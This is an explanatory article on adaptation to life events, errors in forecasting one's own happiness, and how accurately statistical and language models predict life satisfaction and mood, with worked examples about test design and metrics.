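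*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined longitudinal data from 188 publications and 65,911 people. Most events affected people's evaluations of their lives more strongly and consistently than their feelings. An adviser trained on momentary feelings would therefore tend to predict smaller effects than one trained on life satisfaction. The team also found that how desirable an event seemed did not explain the differences between events, so a programmer can't fill gaps in the data by guessing from whether an event sounds good or bad.

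Newer work tries to separate the effects of events that happen close together. A couple may move in together, marry and have a child within three years, and a study of marriage alone could attribute the pleasure of living together to the wedding. In *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025) compared ways of handling this overlap, using data on 40,121 Germans and 41,402 events. Krämer told PsyPost (*Happiness and life events*) that results for relationships and childbirth depended on whether researchers analysed the events separately or together.

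### The idea of a happiness set point

If people adapted fully to everything, an AI could do almost nothing to raise their long-term happiness. Set-point theory comes close to this view, holding that after any event each person soon returns to their own level of happiness. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed an early version in 1971, the "hedonic treadmill", on which people keep moving but never get any happier. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen argued that trying to become happier is futile because genes determine the level.

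The best-known evidence for adaptation came from a 1978 study of lottery winners and people with spinal-cord injuries. The winners were not significantly happier than a comparison group, and the injured people were happier than one might expect. Lucas, Clark and colleagues showed in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* that this is weak evidence. The study included few winners, and they were slightly happier than the comparison group, while the injured people were substantially less happy. Nobody had measured either group's happiness before the win or injury. If the injured people had been unusually happy young athletes, they could have become much less happy and still seemed only moderately unhappy.

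Studies that followed people over time gave better evidence of adaptation. Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing surveyed Australians for eight years and found that people reacted strongly to good and bad events, then moved back towards their usual levels of happiness. They also found that happy people kept having more good events and unhappy people more bad ones. A person's happiness may therefore stay steady partly because similar events keep happening to them, and an adviser that changed this pattern of events might change how happy they usually are.

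Lucas and colleagues then followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for up to 15 years. On average, people adapted to changes in marital status, but individuals differed widely. Those who reacted most strongly at first were still far from their old level of happiness years later, and many moved in the opposite direction from what adaptation theory predicts. Such differences can cancel out in an average. If half of a group of widows end up one point lower than before and half one point higher, the average change is zero, although nobody has returned to her old level.

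This is strong evidence against a fixed set point for everyone, and the lasting effects of unemployment are further evidence. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, a handbook chapter, describes the current consensus as a middle position in which most people's happiness is fairly stable, but large and lasting changes do happen. Richard Lucas said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* that "adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter".

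An adviser would like to know in advance who will adapt. The German study of divorce, bereavement and unemployment found that people varied continuously around the average and did not fall into a few distinct types. Yap and colleagues also found that personality traits did not consistently change how people's satisfaction responded to stressful events. A personality test is therefore unlikely to reveal whether the nurse would get used to living far from her family.

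### Why people misjudge their future feelings

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert study affective forecasting, which means predicting one's own feelings. They use the term impact bias for the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect those feelings.

One explanation is focalism, in which people imagining a future event overlook everything else that will fill their days. The nurse may picture herself alone in a new flat on her mother's birthday, and forget that most days in the new city would consist of shifts, meals and chats with colleagues. Another explanation is that people underestimate how well they cope with bad events. Gilbert and Wilson compare the ability to cope to an immune system, and call this mistake immune neglect.

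The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin developed a related idea called projection bias, in which people assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Odermatt and Stutzer adapted it to forecasts of satisfaction. In simple form:

forecast = (1 − *α*) × future satisfaction + *α* × present satisfaction

The forecast is correct if *α* is 0, and the person expects to feel exactly as they do now if *α* is 1. With an *α* of 0.5, a widow who rates her life at 5 today and will rate it at 7 in five years would forecast 6. In Odermatt and Stutzer's version, *α* also covers unforeseen changes in circumstances, such as meeting a new partner.

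Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the way researchers asked their questions produced some of the impact bias. Suppose a researcher asks the nurse how happy she would be in general a year after losing her job. She might instead rate how she would feel about losing the job, and say 3. If she does lose it, and a year later rates her happiness in general at 6, the researcher will record an error of three points, even though she answered two different questions and both answers may be right. Mentioning the job also makes it seem more important than it will be on an ordinary day.

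Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, and Levine's team answered that the bias was "both dead and alive". The team's objection is serious for studies that ask about a particular event, but people also seem to neglect adaptation. Odermatt and Stutzer cite experiments by Peter Ubel and colleagues in which asking people to think about adaptation reduced their errors about living with a disability or in a better climate. A better test of the bias would use forecasts that mention no event.

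### German forecasts checked five years later

The German panel contains such forecasts. Every year from 1991 to 2004, participants rated how satisfied they were with their lives and then, on the same scale, how they thought they would feel in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecasts people made in their first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five years later. The widowhood analysis used 183,532 yearly observations from 30,978 people, including many who had not lost a spouse and served as a comparison group.

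Newly widowed people forecast their future satisfaction at 5.80 on average, but average satisfaction five years after the death was 6.84. Widowhood doesn't explain the whole gap, because older Germans tend to be too pessimistic about the future. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore measured how far people's forecasts and satisfaction had each moved from their normal levels, adjusting for age. The error in the table is the expected change minus the actual change.

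| Event | Change in first year | Expected change after five years | Actual change after five to six years | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Unemployment after a plant closure | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
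| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Widowed people expected to recover about half of what they had lost, but on average they recovered all of it. Unemployed and disabled people were also too pessimistic, and newly married people were too optimistic. The value of *α* was about 0.5 for widowhood and marriage, 0.56 for disability and 0.33 for unemployment.

People who had separated correctly expected, on average, to be back to normal in five years. The forecasting error for divorce was small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence is also weak for marriage, where the error shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people with both a forecast and a later rating. The errors for widowhood and unemployment persisted in every sample they tried.

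Plant closures help rule out one explanation for the pessimism of unemployed people, which is that gloom could cause both their job loss and their poor forecasts. People who have become gloomy may work less well and lose their jobs as a result, but a plant closure also lays off cheerful workers. The 358 people who became unemployed this way made a forecasting error more than twice as large as that of unemployed people in general.

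People can mispredict their happiness for reasons other than failing to foresee adaptation. A widow, for example, may be too pessimistic because she doesn't expect to find a new partner and then does. To separate these causes, Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people whose status had not changed for at least five years. Someone who stayed widowed can't have been too pessimistic about finding a new spouse, so if her forecast was too gloomy, she probably didn't expect to adapt.

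People who remained widowed still underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.63 points, and those who remained disabled did so by 0.32. This is good evidence that people adapt to both conditions more than they expect. Among people who stayed married, the error was smaller and could be due to chance. People who stayed unemployed were, if anything, too optimistic, but there were few of them and this result could also be due to chance. Their satisfaction hardly recovered, so there was almost no adaptation for them to foresee. Unemployed people in general may therefore be pessimistic because they underestimate their chances of finding work.

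Odermatt and Stutzer tested several other explanations:

- **Copying the previous answer.** The panel always asked about the present first, so people could have based their forecast on the number they had just given. But people who had separated forecast something quite different from their current satisfaction, which simple copying can't explain.
- **Reminders of the event.** In five of the years, people answered a question about changes in their family just before the satisfaction questions. Their forecasts were not significantly different in those years.
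- **Politeness.** A recent widow may not want to tell an interviewer that she expects to be happy again. About a third of questionnaires were completed in private, and the errors in those were similar or slightly larger.
- **A shifting scale.** Widowed and unemployed people's later ratings of the previous year matched what they had said at the time, which suggests that they were still using the scale in the same way. Odermatt and Stutzer could not run this test properly for disability or marriage.

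None of these checks is decisive, and the first doesn't rule out that some forecasts are biased towards how people feel when they make them. That bias would still be a real forecasting error if it affected people's decisions in the same way.

Experience might correct such errors, but few people are widowed more than once. Odermatt and Stutzer found signs that people forecast better after a second marriage or spell of unemployment, but called this result exploratory. Other researchers have found errors shared by large groups in the same panel. Young Germans were too optimistic about the next five years, and old Germans were too pessimistic. East Germans were much too optimistic after the Berlin Wall fell, but their errors shrank considerably within about five years.

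### Training on choices, expectations or later reports

A developer could train an AI on people's choices, much as economists infer utility from them, but this works only if people know how the options will turn out for them. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found that people usually choose the option they predict will make them happier. Errors in those predictions can therefore affect their choices and what a model learns from them.

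Suppose a developer wants a model to forecast life satisfaction five years after the death of a spouse, for people who normally rate their lives at 7. A model trained on the forecasts of newly widowed people will learn to predict about 6.4, while one trained on ratings collected five years later will learn to predict about 7. The first model would pass a test against other people's forecasts because those forecasts contain the same mistake.

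Choices can mislead a model about the nurse's decision in a similar way. According to the University of Basel's *Happiness research*, a news release on Odermatt and Stutzer's study, people adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances. If many nurses took better-paid jobs far from home because they overestimated how long they would enjoy the money, a model trained on their choices would learn that the money was worth the distance. Training on their ratings from five years later could teach it the opposite.

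Later ratings still leave out people who have stopped answering, and they can make an injustice look harmless once people have got used to it. The developer also has to choose when to collect them. One year after the event, marriage looks like a gain of about 0.3 points and separation like a loss of 0.6, but after five years both effects are close to zero. A model trained only on ratings from the first year would tend to advise people against leaving a bad marriage.

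Looking only at the fifth year would also be a mistake, because it ignores the years in between. Odermatt and Stutzer's six yearly figures after widowhood add up to a loss of about 1.9 points, the same as being one point below normal for nearly two years. A model can include this loss if it predicts the whole path, but one trained only on the final rating would treat the death of a spouse as having almost no effect on happiness.

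People's own forecasts are still useful inputs. The nurse's forecast may reflect things about her family that no survey records. A developer can give it to the model along with the other facts and train the model to match later ratings. With enough data on similar people, the model could learn that newly widowed people tend to be about 0.6 points too pessimistic, while newly separated people are about right. It could then correct forecasts only where people usually go wrong.

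## How accurately trained models predict wellbeing

A model trained on later ratings could correct people's own forecasts, but only if it is accurate for people and dates outside its training data. Researchers measure this with a held-out test, in which they set some records aside and train the model on the rest. They then give the model only the inputs from the records set aside, such as each person's age and job, and compare its predictions with the ratings in those records.

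Without such a test, a model can look accurate because it has memorised its training data. Suppose the records include only one 34-year-old nurse with two sisters and a rented flat, and she rates her life at 6. A flexible model can learn that this exact combination means 6, which reduces its training error but doesn't help it predict another nurse's rating.

The test records also must not be used for smaller decisions, such as how complex the model may be. In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) trained models on 80% of the records from the German, British and American surveys and tested them on the other 20%. To choose the settings, they split the training data into four parts, fitted each model on three and checked it on the fourth, then repeated this until every part had been used for checking.

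### Choosing the test data

An app that has followed the nurse for a year might have to predict her mood at a moment it missed, tomorrow, or next year. A newly installed app has to predict the mood of someone it has no data on. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so researchers have to test an app on the same kind of prediction it will make in use. They must hold out whole days of data from training to find out how well it will do tomorrow, and all the data from some people to find out how well it will do for new users.

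*Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (Bautista-Salinas, Roca González and colleagues, 2019), a small Spanish study, shows how much the choice can matter. Four people aged 55 to 67 wore a wristband that recorded movement, heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity, and reported their mood on their phones about five times a day for up to 15 days. Each gave between 42 and 64 answers, which is very little data for training a model. The team therefore assumed that each reported mood had lasted for a longer period, such as an hour, and cut the recording from that period into one-minute pieces, each labelled with that mood.

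When the team trained on a random 75% of the pieces and tested on the rest, the best personal model identified the mood correctly 90% of the time. When they held out one complete day at a time, accuracy fell below 40%. Random guessing would have been right 25% to 33% of the time, since the models chose among three moods for three participants and four moods for the fourth.

The random split put neighbouring minutes in both the training and test sets. If a man reported contentment while warm and sitting still at three o'clock on Tuesday, the model could match a test minute to the training minutes around it without learning how contentment affects the body. Four people are too few to show how far accuracy usually falls, but the same flaw can inflate the results of any study in which neighbouring records share a label.

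### High accuracy when most people are content

A model can also score well because one answer is much more common than the others. Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) used a Danish survey of about 19,000 people aged 16 to 64 to predict whether each person was content or discontented. Their best model was right for 93.80% of people in the test, but its macro-F1, a score that gives both groups equal weight, was only 73.00%.

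In an invented example that reproduces both figures, 930 of 1,000 people are content and 70 are discontented. The model finds 30 of the discontented people, misses 40, and wrongly labels 22 content people as discontented. It makes 62 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93.8%. A program that labelled everyone content would be 93% accurate but would find none of the discontented people.

To calculate macro-F1, researchers first work out two numbers for each group. Precision is the share of the model's "discontented" labels that are correct, here 30 out of 52, or 58%. Recall is the share of discontented people that the model finds, here 30 out of 70, or 43%. The F1 score combines them:

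F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.49 for the discontented group and 0.97 for the content group, and their average, the macro-F1, is 0.73. The program that calls everybody content gets an F1 of 0 for the discontented group, so its macro-F1 is only 0.48. For an AI meant to help unhappy people, macro-F1 is much more informative than accuracy.

The Danish result is even less impressive given the model's inputs. Khan and colleagues reduced 243 questions to the 27 most useful, which include whether the person is depressed and how content they are with their job. The model is therefore partly predicting one feeling from others that the same person reported in the same survey. This could let a survey leave out a question, but it is little evidence of whether a model could predict contentment from the circumstances of someone's life. The model also isn't forecasting,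 because its inputs and label come from the same time.

### Forecasting distress a week ahead

The benchmark in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real forecast. It used the College Experience Sensing dataset, which followed 215 students at Dartmouth College in the United States between 2017 and 2022. The students' phones recorded sleep, movement, location and phone use, and the students answered a short questionnaire about anxiety and depression, scored from 0 to 12. The researchers divided the scores into four levels: normal, mild, moderate and severe.

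Each model used one week of a student's phone data to predict the student's level at the end of the following week. For each student, the researchers trained on the earliest 70% of the records, used the next 10% to choose settings, and tested on the last 20%. The test therefore covers later records from students who were already in the training data.

It is only partly a forecast, however, because the questionnaire covers the previous two weeks and the model already has phone data from the first. A student who was very anxious in the first week may score high even if the second went well. A cleaner test would use a label that covers only the days after the phone data end.

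The best model was a Transformer, a type of neural network that weighs different parts of a sequence against one another. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.58 and an accuracy of 64%. Always answering "normal" would give an accuracy of 55% but a macro-F1 of only 0.18. The table shows the Transformer's results at each level.

| Level of distress | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 73% | 0.77 |
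| Mild | 51% | 53% | 0.52 |
| Moderate | 30% | 55% | 0.39 |
| Severe | 92% | 49% | 0.64 |

When the Transformer predicted severe distress, it was nearly always right, but it missed half of the severe cases. Its predictions of moderate distress were wrong 70% of the time. A university could reasonably use the predictions of severe distress to offer help to some students, but it couldn't assume that everyone else was well.

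Much of this accuracy comes from including the student's identity as an input. Feng and colleagues ran each model with and without it, and adding it raised the neural networks' macro-F1 by 0.29 to 0.36. Without it, the Transformer's macro-F1 is about 0.29, and its precision for severe distress falls from 92% to 4%. A simpler neural network's macro-F1 falls to 0.18, the same as always answering "normal".

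Including each student's identity in the data lets a model learn their usual level of distress. If a student has reported severe distress in most earlier weeks, predicting it again will probably be right, whatever her phone has recorded. The simpler network and the Transformer also had identical precision and recall for severe distress, which would make sense if both had mainly learned to recognise the same students. Learning a user's usual level helps an app that has followed them for months, but it doesn't help with a new user or with the first severe episode of a student who has always been well.

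Comparing the models with a rule that simply repeats each student's last reported level would be a fairer test of what the phone data add. The main comparison of fourteen models doesn't include that rule, but the language models' results may give a rough idea of how well it would do. The researchers gave each language model the phone data as a text table, along with labelled examples chosen for being recent or similar to the case in question. GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3 all scored about 0.44, within 0.001 of one another. Models of such different sizes would score almost the same if they mostly copied the examples' labels. Without examples, two of the Qwen models classified every case as normal, and GPT-4.1 classified nearly every case as mild. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

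*A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting* (Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) also found large gains from personal data, although it forecast behaviour instead of mood. The researchers trained shared models to predict step counts, screen time and sleep up to eight days ahead, then trained each model further on one person's data. The personal training reduced the typical error by 43% to 60% for sleep, 19% to 36% for screen time and 16% to 46% for steps. The researchers kept test participants out of the shared training but do not mention holding back any of those participants' days from the personal training, so the gains may be overstated.

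They compared their models with a rule that repeats the last value. For the next night's sleep, the rule had a typical error of 25 minutes, and PatchTST, one of the leading shared models, had one of 26. People's sleep is regular, so a model that pulls everyone's predictions towards the average can do worse than assuming tonight will be like last night. Life satisfaction is also fairly stable for most people, so a model of wellbeing should have to beat the same rule.

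### New users and other countries

An AI used by millions of people would constantly have to make predictions for people who were not in its training data, many of them in countries with little data. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data* (Kalpande, Shirke and Lone, 2026) tested models on new people in six countries. The 167 students in the data had reported their mood about every half hour for four weeks. In each round, the researchers held out about a fifth of the students for testing, so no one appeared in both the training and test data.

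The models classified people's current moods as positive, neutral or negative, using phone data from five minutes before each mood report to five minutes after it. The researchers evaluated them by AUROC, which for each type of mood is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a moment with that mood than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Models trained on pooled data from all six countries mostly scored below about 0.55 in India, Mexico, Paraguay and the United Kingdom, which is little better than guessing. They reached about 0.60 in Denmark and 0.62 in China. A model that can barely identify a new user's present mood is unlikely to forecast that user's later moods from the same data.

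Kalpande and colleagues did much better with a model that has one part shared between countries and one part trained separately in each. Its average AUROC was 0.744, and it scored roughly 0.78 to 0.88 in the four countries where the pooled models had done worst. But in China it scored about 0.52, lower than the pooled models. The researchers attributed this to missing data, as they had discarded 17 types of phone measurement there.

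It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting to each country. The adapted model could use every measurement available in each country, while the pooled models could use only those that all six countries had. The researchers also compared several network designs and training lengths under the same testing procedure and reported the best combination, which tends to overstate its performance. India had only 19 participants, so each round of testing there involved about four people.

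Other evidence also suggests that models lose accuracy on new populations. Nicolaou and colleagues cite GLOBEM, a benchmark of depression and mobile sensing data, in which accuracy fell by more than 18% on average. A developer could retrain the model for each country, but this requires local mood reports, which are hardest to get in countries that have no existing data.

### How much surveys explain

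Phone studies are short and mostly involve students. Large household surveys cover whole populations and ask about life satisfaction directly. To judge predictions of a rating, researchers often use R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that a model explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A model that is no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0, and a perfect model has an R² of 1.

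Oparina and colleagues report that standard models of individual wellbeing have an R² of no more than 0.15. Their own standard inputs include age, marital status, income, health, work and home ownership. They compared linear regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each input, with methods that can learn more complicated patterns. Random forests, for example, average the predictions of many decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions. The more flexible methods did somewhat better. The improvement was small in absolute terms but substantial compared with the contribution of an important variable such as health.

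Adding more variables improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. When the researchers used nearly everything the surveys recorded, about 450 variables in the German and British data and 67 in the American data, R² roughly doubled for both regression and machine learning, but still reached only 0.25 to 0.32. The researchers considered 0.30 about the maximum for these surveys. In early tests, neural networks predicted no better than linear regression.

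A model with an R² of 0.30 still makes large errors for individuals. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 2 points. A model's typical error is 2 × √(1 − R²), which is about 1.8 points for an R² of 0.15 and 1.7 points for 0.30. The nurse's adviser would therefore typically be wrong about her rating by nearly two points, even after asking her hundreds of questions. These errors largely cancel out across a city, so the same model could still help a government estimate average satisfaction.

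The limit of 0.30 applies to these surveys and inputs, and doesn't prove that wellbeing is inherently unpredictable. Part of the remaining variation is noise in people's answers, which no model can predict. Some of it probably reflects things that surveys record poorly, such as whether a marriage is affectionate. The researchers also excluded other reports of subjective wellbeing and mental health, the kind of answers that made the Danish model look accurate. A person's own earlier ratings would probably improve the predictions considerably, since personal data helped in the phone studies.

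The most important facts were largely the same across algorithms: health, material conditions and social relationships. To measure a fact's importance, the researchers shuffled it between people and recorded how much R² fell. If predictions get much worse when health data are shuffled, the model relies heavily on health. This doesn't show whether improving a person's health would make them happier, because unhappiness may also damage health.

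The researchers trained and tested each model on a single year or wave of a survey, so it predicted ratings from facts recorded at the same time and did not forecast later ones. This can make prediction easier. If the nurse comes to the interview after a bad night shift, she may describe both her health and her life more gloomily than usual, and the model can use one answer to predict the other. To test a forecast, researchers would have to predict her rating in 2018 from what she said in 2013.

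Older projects tried to forecast later events in people's lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams received data on American families from a child's birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression with four inputs. The Danish model life2vec, published in 2023, used sequences of recorded events such as jobs, moves and diagnoses to predict who would die within four years, and it did so more accurately than earlier methods. But good forecasts of death don't imply good forecasts of satisfaction, which people have to report themselves, whereas deaths are recorded in a register.

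### Language models and people in other countries

A language model can predict someone's life satisfaction without training on survey records, because it has learned from text about many people's lives. Researchers describe a person's age, income, health and other characteristics in a prompt, and the model outputs a rating. This would be useful in places where surveys are rare or expensive.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with ordinary regression, using World Values Survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. On a 20% test sample, the regression's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average. The language models' average errors ranged from 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 to 1.80 points for Gemma 3.

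The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to the survey's own ratings. But anyone who has such ratings can run a regression with little effort. Where there are no ratings, this kind of regression isn't an alternative to the language model, but the language model was also least accurate there. Errors were larger in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet, probably because less of the models' training text comes from those countries.

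The models also made countries look too similar. After adjustment for facts such as income, health and work, countries in the real data ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, even though the prompts named the country. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and the models largely missed this. They also underestimated how badly off people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were.

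Some of the errors resemble common opinion about what makes people happy. Three of the four models gave education much more weight than it has in the data after controlling for income and other factors. All four overestimated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and gave too little weight to income and how free people feel. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in poorer countries than in rich ones, but the models predicted nearly the same slope in both.

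To test how the models generalise, the researchers gave them invented papers about invented habits. One paper might link listening to unicorn voices with high life satisfaction, and another might link having a dinosaur companion with low satisfaction. The researchers then asked the models to predict the satisfaction of people whose habits were worded somewhere between the two. For GPT, Gemma and LLaMA, predicted satisfaction changed gradually as the wording moved from one habit to the other, although no paper had mentioned the habits in between. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that similar wording can shift a prediction without supporting facts. An AI adviser could make a similar mistake if it treated a "fresh start in a new city" and an "isolated life in a new city" as different moves because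 one sounds more cheerful.

Giving the models findings from countries underrepresented in their training data substantially improved their predictions, though a gap remained. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their average errors are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) tested six much newer models, again using World Values Survey data, on 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes would be more satisfied. In the real data, each step up a ten-step income scale went with a rise of 0.22 points in satisfaction, while the models predicted rises of 0.24 to 0.28.

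Both studies tested how well models predict people's wellbeing ratings from other answers in the same survey. A household panel would allow a better test, in which a language model reads what someone reported in 2020 and predicts their rating in 2025. Ideally, the panel would collect the later ratings after the model's training ended, so that the model could not have read any results from that year. The obvious baseline would be the person's own 2020 rating.

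### When predictions are too close to the average

The new models still had a serious weakness because their predictions varied much less than people's real answers. Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of life satisfaction within each income group and averaged the results.

| Source of ratings | Average standard deviation | Narrower than real answers by |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | |
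| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

A good predictor's estimates should vary somewhat less than the real ratings. If a model can explain only part of the variation in ratings, its best guess for each person stays fairly close to the average. In the ideal case, the standard deviation of its predictions is √R² times that of the real ratings. Oparina and colleagues could achieve an R² of about 0.30 at most. At that level, the standard deviation of the predictions would be 0.55 × 2.17, or about 1.2, which is 45% smaller than that of the real ratings.

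By this rough standard, the predictions of five of the models are spread somewhat too narrowly, and Gemini's may be spread too widely. Gemini's wider spread is not evidence that it is more accurate, because adding random numbers to any model's predictions would also widen their spread and would make them less accurate. The narrow spread becomes harmful when someone treats the predictions as people's actual ratings.

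The least satisfied people then get the least accurate predictions. Suppose the average rating is 7 and a model shrinks every difference from the average by 60%, but otherwise makes no mistakes. A man who would rate his life at 8 gets a prediction of 7.4, which is close enough. A woman who would rate hers at 2 gets a prediction of 5, so she looks mildly dissatisfied when she is in serious trouble. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the same pattern in the earlier language models, which made their largest errors on people who rated their lives at 4 or below.

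A fixed cut-off makes the problem worse. A support service might contact everyone with a predicted rating of 4 or lower. If real ratings followed a bell curve with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.17, about 8% of people would have a rating that low. With a standard deviation of 0.86, as in GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, only about 1 person in 4,000 would, and the service would conclude that almost nobody needed help.

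It could instead contact the 8% of people with the lowest predictions, whatever their predicted ratings. This works if the model ranks people in roughly the right order, and Powdthavee's results are encouraging for groups. People's satisfaction varies most in the lowest income groups, and all six models reproduced this pattern once he adjusted for the narrower overall spread of their predictions. The models also broadly identified the income groups in which very low ratings were most common, though they often got the percentages wrong.

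This pattern persisted when Powdthavee removed income from the descriptions of 2,000 people. Claude's predictions still varied more for people who were in fact poor, and the pattern was somewhat weaker for Gemini and DeepSeek. The models could apparently infer low income from other facts, such as work, education and hardship. An AI adviser designed to ignore income may therefore still treat a poor person much as it treats other poor people.

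A model that ranks groups correctly can still rank individuals incorrectly. A developer could stretch the predictions until their spread matched the real one, but this would enlarge the errors along with the differences. If a nurse's marriage is falling apart but her records look just like those of a contented colleague, the model will give both women the same prediction, and their predictions will still be identical after stretching.

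## How forecast errors grow with time

The nurse's rating of her life today predicts her rating next year well, but her rating in twenty years less well. Researchers measure this decline with the retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores at two dates. It is 1 if the earlier scores predict the later ones perfectly, and 0 if they are no help.

### Three parts of a rating

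The trait-state model explains why retest correlations fall at first and then level off. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = stable part + slowly changing part + passing part

The stable part is a person's usual level, which never changes. The slowly changing part reflects circumstances such as a good marriage or a long illness. A fraction *a* of it carries over from each year to the next, and new events add to or subtract from it. The passing part, which includes the mood of the day and mistakes in answering, is gone by the next interview.

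*T*, *A* and *S* are the shares of the differences between people (strictly, of the variance) that come from the three parts, in that order. They add up to 1. The passing part contributes nothing to the link between two interviews, so the correlation over *h* years is

*T* + *A* × *aʰ*

For example, if *T* is 0.35, *A* is 0.35, *S* is 0.30 and *a* is 0.9, the correlation is 0.67 after one year, 0.47 after ten and 0.39 after twenty. It never falls below 0.35, because people who are usually more satisfied than others stay that way.

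The best forecast from a single rating moves from the average towards the person's current score in proportion to the correlation between current and future ratings. If the average is 7 and the nurse rates her life at 6, the forecast is 6.3 for next year, 6.5 for ten years ahead and 6.6 for twenty. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error is about 1.5 points after one year and 1.8 after ten or twenty. Guessing the average for everybody gives a typical error of 2.0 points.

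A longer record would help, since years of earlier ratings show a person's usual level. But even an adviser that knew the stable and changing parts exactly would have a typical error of 1.2 points after one year and 1.6 after ten. At ten years, about half of the remaining variance comes from events after the forecast, and the other half from the passing part of the later rating.

Some long-range accuracy is also useless for making decisions. An adviser can forecast the nurse's rating in 2046 better than chance by knowing that she is usually a little less satisfied than other people. That is equally true whether she moves or stays, so it doesn't help her choose. Her choice depends on the part of her satisfaction that changes, which is much harder to forecast.

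### Estimates from long-running surveys

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, fitted a model of this kind to retest correlations from many longitudinal studies. They estimated that changing factors account for 42% to 56% of the reliable variance in life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect, compared with 17% for personality traits. Reliable variance excludes noise, so the corresponding figure in the illustration is 50%.

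In *How stable is happiness?*, Lucas and Donnellan (2007) analysed two national panels and put the stable share of life satisfaction at 34% to 38% and the slowly changing share at 29% to 34%. In *Stability and Change of Well Being*, Schimmack, Krause and colleagues (2009) used 15 years of annual German ratings and a second interview held six weeks after one of the annual ones. They also found that the stable and changing parts were about equal, and that most of the passing part was random error. *Personality and Life Satisfaction in the SOEP* (2019), a post on Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, puts *a* at about 0.9 a year.

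These results agree closely, but they are not independent, because Schimmack worked on several of them and the German panel supplied much of the data. An older analysis of the same panel, *Life Satisfaction Set Point* (Fujita and Diener, 2005), found that ratings were less stable. It followed 3,608 people who answered the question every year from 1984 to 2000. Correlations between pairs of years ranged from 0.24 to 0.63. The fitted curve gives a correlation of about 0.54 after one year, 0.33 after ten and 0.26 after sixteen.

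Noise explains part of the difference from the illustration. People seem to answer more consistently with practice. In the six-week comparison by Schimmack and colleagues, the correlation was 0.71 for long-standing panel members and 0.55 for people answering for the first time. Fujita and Diener's data include everyone's early, less practised answers. But their sample may make life look too steady, because people who answer for seventeen years in a row probably have more settled lives than those who drop out.

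It is hard to tell whether ratings have a stable part or only one that changes very slowly. The table compares Fujita and Diener's curve with two versions of the trait-state model chosen to match it.

| | 1 year | 10 years | 16 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujita and Diener's fitted curve | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.26 | |
| *T* = 0.20, *A* = 0.38, *a* = 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| *T* = 0, *A* = 0.57, *a* = 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

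Both versions of the model fit the data almost perfectly over sixteen years. After forty years, today's rating still weakly predicts future ratings in the version with a stable part, but is almost useless in the version without one. Reviews that combine studies of different lengths give some support to a stable part. According to Schimmack and colleagues, two such reviews found that retest correlations level off at about 0.20 or 0.25, but the longest intervals in the first review came from only 81 people.

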